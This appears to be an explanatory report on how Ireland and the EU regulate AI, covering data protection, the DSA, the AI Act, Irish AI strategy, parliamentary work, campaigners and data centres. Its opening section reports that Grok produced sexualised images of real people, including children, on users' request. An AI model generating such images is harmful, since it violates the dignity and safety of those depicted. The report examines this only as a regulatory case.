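Around the start of 2026, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Some of the images showed children. X restricted the feature in January after protests from governments and the public. The case involves three EU laws and an Irish code, and each gives Ireland a different amount of control.

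Under the GDPR, a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and so is a fake image made from it. In an inquiry it opened in February 2026, the DPC is examining whether X had a legal ground for this use of people's data, assessed the risks in advance, and designed the feature with data protection in mind. The DPC leads on this for the whole EU. Judging by its earlier large inquiries, a decision within the first year would be unusually fast.

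The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January 2026. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, and only the Commission can enforce this duty. It is examining whether X did so before making Grok's features available in the EU. Opening proceedings does not mean that the Commission has found a breach. Its previous DSA case against X opened in December 2023 and led to a €120 million fine in December 2025 for other matters, including the blue checkmarks on accounts.

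Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator and national authority for the DSA, has a supporting role in the Commission's case. *Coimisiun na Mean*, on legalblog.ie, notes that Irish law lets the regulator use its investigative powers to assist the Commission. It can bring its own cases against very large platforms on other DSA duties, provided the Commission has not opened proceedings on the same breach. In November 2025, for instance, it began investigating how X handles users' complaints about content moderation.

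Coimisiún na Meán also enforces the **Online Safety Code**, a binding Irish code for video-sharing platforms with their EU base in Ireland, including X. Its main obligations have applied since July 2025. Platforms must prohibit certain kinds of harmful video, provide ways to report it, and use age checks to keep children away from pornography. The code is based on EU rules for video, so it is poorly suited to the Grok case, which is mostly about still images. It also regulates how platforms handle content that users share, rather than the design of an AI model that creates it.

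The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, so it does not cover the images Grok produced in early 2026. If Grok produced such images now, the EU AI Office would be responsible for enforcing the ban, because Grok runs on its developer's own model and is part of a very large platform. Grok is a general chatbot rather than an app made to generate such images, so a case might depend on whether its safeguards were good enough.

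The ban gives Ireland a larger role in regulating smaller apps. If a developer built a "nudification" app on another company's model and offered it in Ireland, an Irish authority could serve a prohibition notice. But if that authority were Coimisiún na Meán or the DPC, it could not seek a fine until it received the powers it lacks.

### The maximum fines

The ceilings depend on a company's worldwide annual turnover. Where the law gives both a fixed sum and a percentage, the higher one applies. For a hypothetical firm with a turnover of €1 billion, the ceilings would be as follows.

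| Law | Ceiling | Maximum for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, most serious breaches | €20 million or 4% | €40 million |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | €60 million |
| AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €70 million |
| AI Act, most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €30 million |
| AI Act, misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €10 million |
| Online Safety Code | €20 million or 10% | €100 million |

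For a small company, the AI Act uses the lower of the two figures instead. Irish law also caps AI Act fines on public bodies at €1 million.

A company can face penalties under more than one of these laws, although EU law limits double punishment for the same conduct. How soon it has to pay depends on who imposes the fine. A fine from an Irish regulator is not due until an Irish court confirms it. The Commission can collect DSA fines without court confirmation, and a company that challenges one in the EU courts normally has to pay it or provide a bank guarantee in the meantime.

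## National AI policy, parliament, campaigners and data centres

The Irish government sets the regulators' budgets, appoints the data protection commissioners and drafts the laws that give each authority its powers, but ministers do not decide cases against technology companies. The government also wants US companies to keep investing in Ireland, where they pay a large share of the country's tax.

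### The national strategy

Ireland published its first AI strategy, "AI – Here for Good", in July 2021. It covered trustworthy AI, adoption by business, public services, research, skills and infrastructure. The minister of state responsible for AI told the Dáil in February 2025 that the strategy envisaged Ireland as an international leader in using AI, with a "human-centred, ethical approach" (Oireachtas, 2025). The strategy dealt mostly with getting people and companies to use AI well, and much less with supervising the companies that make it.

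The government updated the strategy in November 2024, after ChatGPT had made generative AI popular and the EU had passed the AI Act. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Ireland's National AI Strategy* (2024) kept the original title and structure but revised the actions. The additions included a National AI Research Nexus to bring researchers together, new pilot projects in the public sector, and a "safe space" for civil servants to experiment with AI.

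A broader strategy, *Digital Ireland*, followed in February 2026 and runs to 2030. The Department of the Taoiseach's *Government Publishes new Digital & AI Strategy* (2026) lists many of the strategy's 90 commitments, including the AI Office of Ireland, a large AI research centre, and a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies can test AI under supervision. The Taoiseach (prime minister) said the strategy would strengthen Ireland as a "regulatory hub" and as a location for investment. His department leads the work, and the cabinet committee on the economy, trade and competitiveness oversees it.

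The strategy promises that digital regulators will be "sufficiently resourced and skilled", but in the same commitment it encourages "an approach that enables innovation and competitiveness". The announcement gave no figure for the extra resources. The Digital Regulators Group, which includes the DPC, Coimisiún na Meán and the competition and communications regulators, welcomed the strategy and its promise of better coordination.

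The push for AI adoption has gone well by one measure. Microsoft estimated in September 2026 that 49.9 per cent of working-age people in Ireland use AI, the third-highest share in the world and the highest in Europe. NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026) points out that Microsoft has a significant interest in the spread of AI.

### The AI Ambassador and the Advisory Council

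The government appointed Patricia Scanlon as Ireland's first AI Ambassador in 2022. The role is to explain AI to the public and businesses and to promote its use, and it carries no regulatory power. Scanlon founded SoapBox Labs, which makes speech recognition technology for children, and had worked at Bell Labs and IBM.

She also chairs the AI Advisory Council, which first met in January 2024. Its members are volunteers from a range of backgrounds. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council* lists the law professor Deirdre Ahern among them. The council answers government requests, advises on subjects of its own choosing, and speaks publicly about trustworthy AI. The department provides its secretariat.

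The council presented its first main set of advice in February 2025. The Government of Ireland's *Ireland’s AI Advisory Council Report to Government* describes papers in six areas, including facial recognition in public services and the effect of AI on the creative sector. For the creative sector, the council wanted the government to review copyright and licensing and to pass a specific law against making deepfakes of people without their consent, according to eolas Magazine's *AI Advisory Council recommendations to secure Ireland’s position in the AI ecosystem*.

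The 2026 strategy has many commitments on research, skills and business adoption, but neither a copyright review nor a deepfake law is among the main actions the government announced. The new EU ban on sexual deepfakes does not cover other deepfakes, such as a fake political speech.

The National Economic and Social Council (NESC), which advises the Taoiseach, published *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* in April 2026. The report argues that organisations should start from a clearly defined need and use AI only where it adds value. According to the Department of the Taoiseach's *NESC Report* (2026), the government welcomed NESC's report, which set out five priority areas.

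### Tax and jobs

Foreign-owned multinationals pay over 80 per cent of Ireland's corporation tax, which brings in more than a quarter of the state's tax revenue. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, which monitors the government's budgets, estimated that three companies paid about 46 per cent of all corporation tax in 2024. Tax records are confidential, but economists generally take the three to be Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly.

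Jobs are less concentrated in a few companies than tax revenue is. US companies directly employ about 210,000 people in Ireland, according to the American Chamber of Commerce Ireland, or roughly one worker in 13. Many of them work in pharmaceuticals and medical devices. If one of the largest taxpayers moved its profits elsewhere, the budget would suffer far more than employment. Some of those profits come from intellectual property, which a company can move more easily than a factory. The government has set up two savings funds to reduce its reliance on this tax revenue.

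### Data centres and the electricity grid

Data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office. Urban homes used 18 per cent in 2024.

Most of the data centres are around Dublin, where the grid has little spare capacity. In 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to assess new data centre applications by location, and by whether the centre could generate its own power and reduce demand when asked. EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, then said it did not expect to offer new connections in the Dublin region until 2028. Developers with existing contracts could still go ahead, so electricity use continued to rise.

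Under a policy the CRU adopted in December 2025, a new data centre must have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match the full capacity it requests and supply the wholesale market. Within about six years, it must also meet 80 per cent of its annual demand with renewable electricity from new projects in Ireland. Grid operators must still consider whether the local network can cope, so meeting both conditions does not guarantee a connection in Dublin.

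To meet these conditions, a hypothetical data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts would need about 270 megawatts of new wind farms, assuming they produced 30 per cent of their maximum output on average. The largest AI training sites in the US use many times as much power as this data centre would. Ireland is therefore unlikely to host such sites soon, though companies may still find it worth building smaller facilities there to run finished models.

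None of this changes which companies the DPC supervises, since a company can train a model in Texas and still answer to Dublin.

### Whether dependence weakens regulation

Critics argue that a country this reliant on a few companies will hesitate to regulate them strictly. Music industry witnesses told an Oireachtas (parliamentary) committee in November 2026 that people abroad see Ireland this way, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026). James Geoghegan, a TD (member of parliament) for Fine Gael, a governing party, called a spokesman's remarks "fairly charged". The committee planned to question the enterprise department about them.

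The government has sided with a large US company before. It spent years in the EU courts opposing an order to collect about €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, and lost in 2024. Pressure from Washington adds to its incentive to do so again. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to US companies, and the US is one of Ireland's most important export markets.

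The government responds that strict and predictable regulation is part of what Ireland offers investors. Niamh Smyth, the minister of state for AI, presented the AI Bill as essential to protecting citizens while supporting innovation, according to Anglo Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026). In its 2026 strategy, the government promises to support competitiveness "while protecting data privacy and fundamental rights". Ministers can also point out that the DPC is independent by law, took X to court and fined Google.

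The evidence that economic dependence affects individual cases is circumstantial. The DPC's low proposed fines on Meta could reflect that dependence, or the caution of a regulator that expects to defend every decision in the Irish courts. The government's influence is easier to see in its own choices, such as appointing a former Facebook lobbyist as a commissioner and letting the DPC's budget grow more slowly than its caseload. Other EU authorities can overrule a weak DPC decision, but they have no say over the DPC's appointments or budget.

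### The parliamentary committee on AI

The Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence examines how Ireland develops, uses and regulates AI, and makes recommendations. It cannot investigate a company for breaking the law or change a regulator's decision. It has nine TDs and five senators, according to *Any shifts in employment patterns as a result of AI*, an article in The Journal by the committee's first chair, Malcolm Byrne. He argues that regulation and innovation complement each other.

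The Oireachtas AI Committee began its hearings in June 2025. Its witnesses have included civil liberties campaigners, the state's human rights commission and people from many other sectors. In October 2026, David Hickton, an American professor, spoke to the committee about cyber resilience and public trust (ADAPT, *David Hickton addresses Oireachtas AI Committee*).

The first interim report of the Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, published in December 2025 after seven public meetings, made 85 recommendations, according to William Fry's *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations*. The committee wanted the AI Office to lead a coordinated approach across government and asked to be made permanent, RTÉ reported. It also recommended a national register of AI risks and a Citizens' Assembly, in which members of the public would consider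 AI policy, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*.

The report called the AI Act a "minimum baseline", which implies that Ireland could go further. The government has not taken that view and describes its 2026 law as a technical measure that adds nothing to companies' duties under the AI Act, according to Lynch and Davis.

The committee also wanted an AI Office with enough independence, money and technical experts. The reason, according to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*, is that the state uses AI itself, so an office that also supports the regulators could face a conflict of interest. The second interim report, published on 9 June 2026, made 39 recommendations and again called for an office outside any government department, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August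 Deadline Looms* (2026).

The government published its Bill ten days later and made the Office an independent statutory body. That met the main demand, although the minister can still direct parts of the Office's work. The second report came too late to shape the Bill much, but the committee had been hearing the same argument since October 2025.

The Citizens' Assembly has made less progress. On the day the second report came out, Geoghegan was still calling on the government to set one up, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

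Two days later the Taoiseach appointed a new chair, Naoise Ó Cearúil, a TD from his own party. According to Fianna Fáil's *Ó Cearúil Appointed Chairperson of Oireachtas Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ó Cearúil worked in the AI industry before entering politics and has recently made proposals to help workers adapt to AI. In October, as the committee was completing its third report, Brennan (2026) reported in *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'* that some members had tried to weaken it.

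### What campaigners and researchers want

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wants stronger enforcement of existing laws. It told the AI committee in October 2025 that the AI Office should have its own budget and commissioner, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025). RTÉ reported that it also wanted the Office to employ enough technical experts, on the model of the DPC. The ICCL is one of the DPC's harshest critics, but it evidently objects to how the DPC has used its powers rather than how the state set it up.

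The Irish Council for Civil Liberties also asked how public bodies decide to use AI and how they will tell the people affected. The 2026 law created a separate AI Office, but not a commissioner.

The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), a state body, has similar concerns. It warned the AI committee against an "anti-regulation discourse" that would remove protections for the sake of corporate profits (IHREC, *AI poses threats to privacy, dignity, and equality if not properly regulated*). In May 2026 it told the enterprise committee that the planned oversight of AI was not independent enough (IHREC, *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation*, 2026).

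Artists' groups are mainly concerned about copyright and income. In November 2026 they told an Oireachtas committee that AI companies were engaged in "industrial extraction" of their work, according to The Irish Times' *Irish artists raise concerns over ‘industrial extraction’ of work to train AI* (2026). They also complained that publicly funded organisations had used AI-generated material in promotions. The DPC can do little about these concerns because the GDPR protects personal data, not ownership of creative work.

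Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who founded the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin in 2024, has studied racist and other abusive content in AI training datasets. She argues for independent audits that have consequences for the companies. A regulator would need the same kind of technical work to test a company's claims about its own model.

PauseAI Ireland has a much more ambitious aim and appears to have a much smaller public record in Irish policymaking. It belongs to PauseAI, an international campaign begun in 2023 for a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can make them safely. No Irish regulator could order such a pause under the GDPR or the AI Act.

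### Ireland's position abroad

In September 2026 the Taoiseach backed international controls on the most advanced AI, joining more than 20 leaders in signing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the UN General Assembly. The text, which NewsIreland.EU published in full, calls for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also calls for UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

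The declaration is not binding and contains no call for a pause. Its demands on companies go beyond what Ireland can require alone, so within the EU they would mostly be the responsibility of the Commission, whose president also signed.

### The EU Council Presidency and the GDPR

Ireland holds the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate laws, from 1 July to 31 December 2026. The government organised its programme around competitiveness, values and security. The February strategy promised an International AI and Digital Summit as a flagship event and committed Ireland to seek an EU decision on a minimum age for social media, and to act alone if necessary.

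A presidency chairs most meetings of national officials, drafts compromise texts and negotiates with the European Parliament for the Council. Other governments expect it to be neutral. But Ireland's strategy also promises to "influence and advance the EU's digital simplification agenda", which includes changes to the GDPR that the DPC would be the first to apply to most large US technology firms. The changes need a qualified majority of member states and the Parliament's agreement, so Ireland cannot pass them alone.

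The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 in a separate law from the Digital Omnibus on AI. Three of them matter most for AI training:

- The GDPR would state that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, unless people's rights outweigh those interests or another law requires consent. People would have an unconditional right to object.
- A company that had tried to keep special category data, such as health information, out of its training data could keep what remained if removing it would take disproportionate effort. It would have to stop the model from revealing that data.
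- Information would not count as personal data for a company that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person.

Max Schrems of noyb objects that AI companies could then use everything people have ever entered into digital systems. Campaigners told The Irish Times in September that the proposals put the interests of private AI firms above citizens' rights. Noyb also argues that a right to object means little to people who do not know a company has their data.

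The Commission replies that the changes clarify the law and keep the GDPR's main protections, and that European companies need this certainty to compete. This is largely right on legitimate interests, because the EDPB had already accepted the same ground in 2024. Schrems has a stronger case on special category data, where the proposal would create a new exception. The narrower definition of personal data could have the widest effect, since it would take some information outside the GDPR for the company holding it. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject that change.

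The changes were still proposals in September 2026 and do not appear to have become law by early December. If the talks continue into 2027, Lithuania will take over as chair. Any new rules would make future training easier to defend, but the DPC's inquiry into X concerns training done under the current GDPR.
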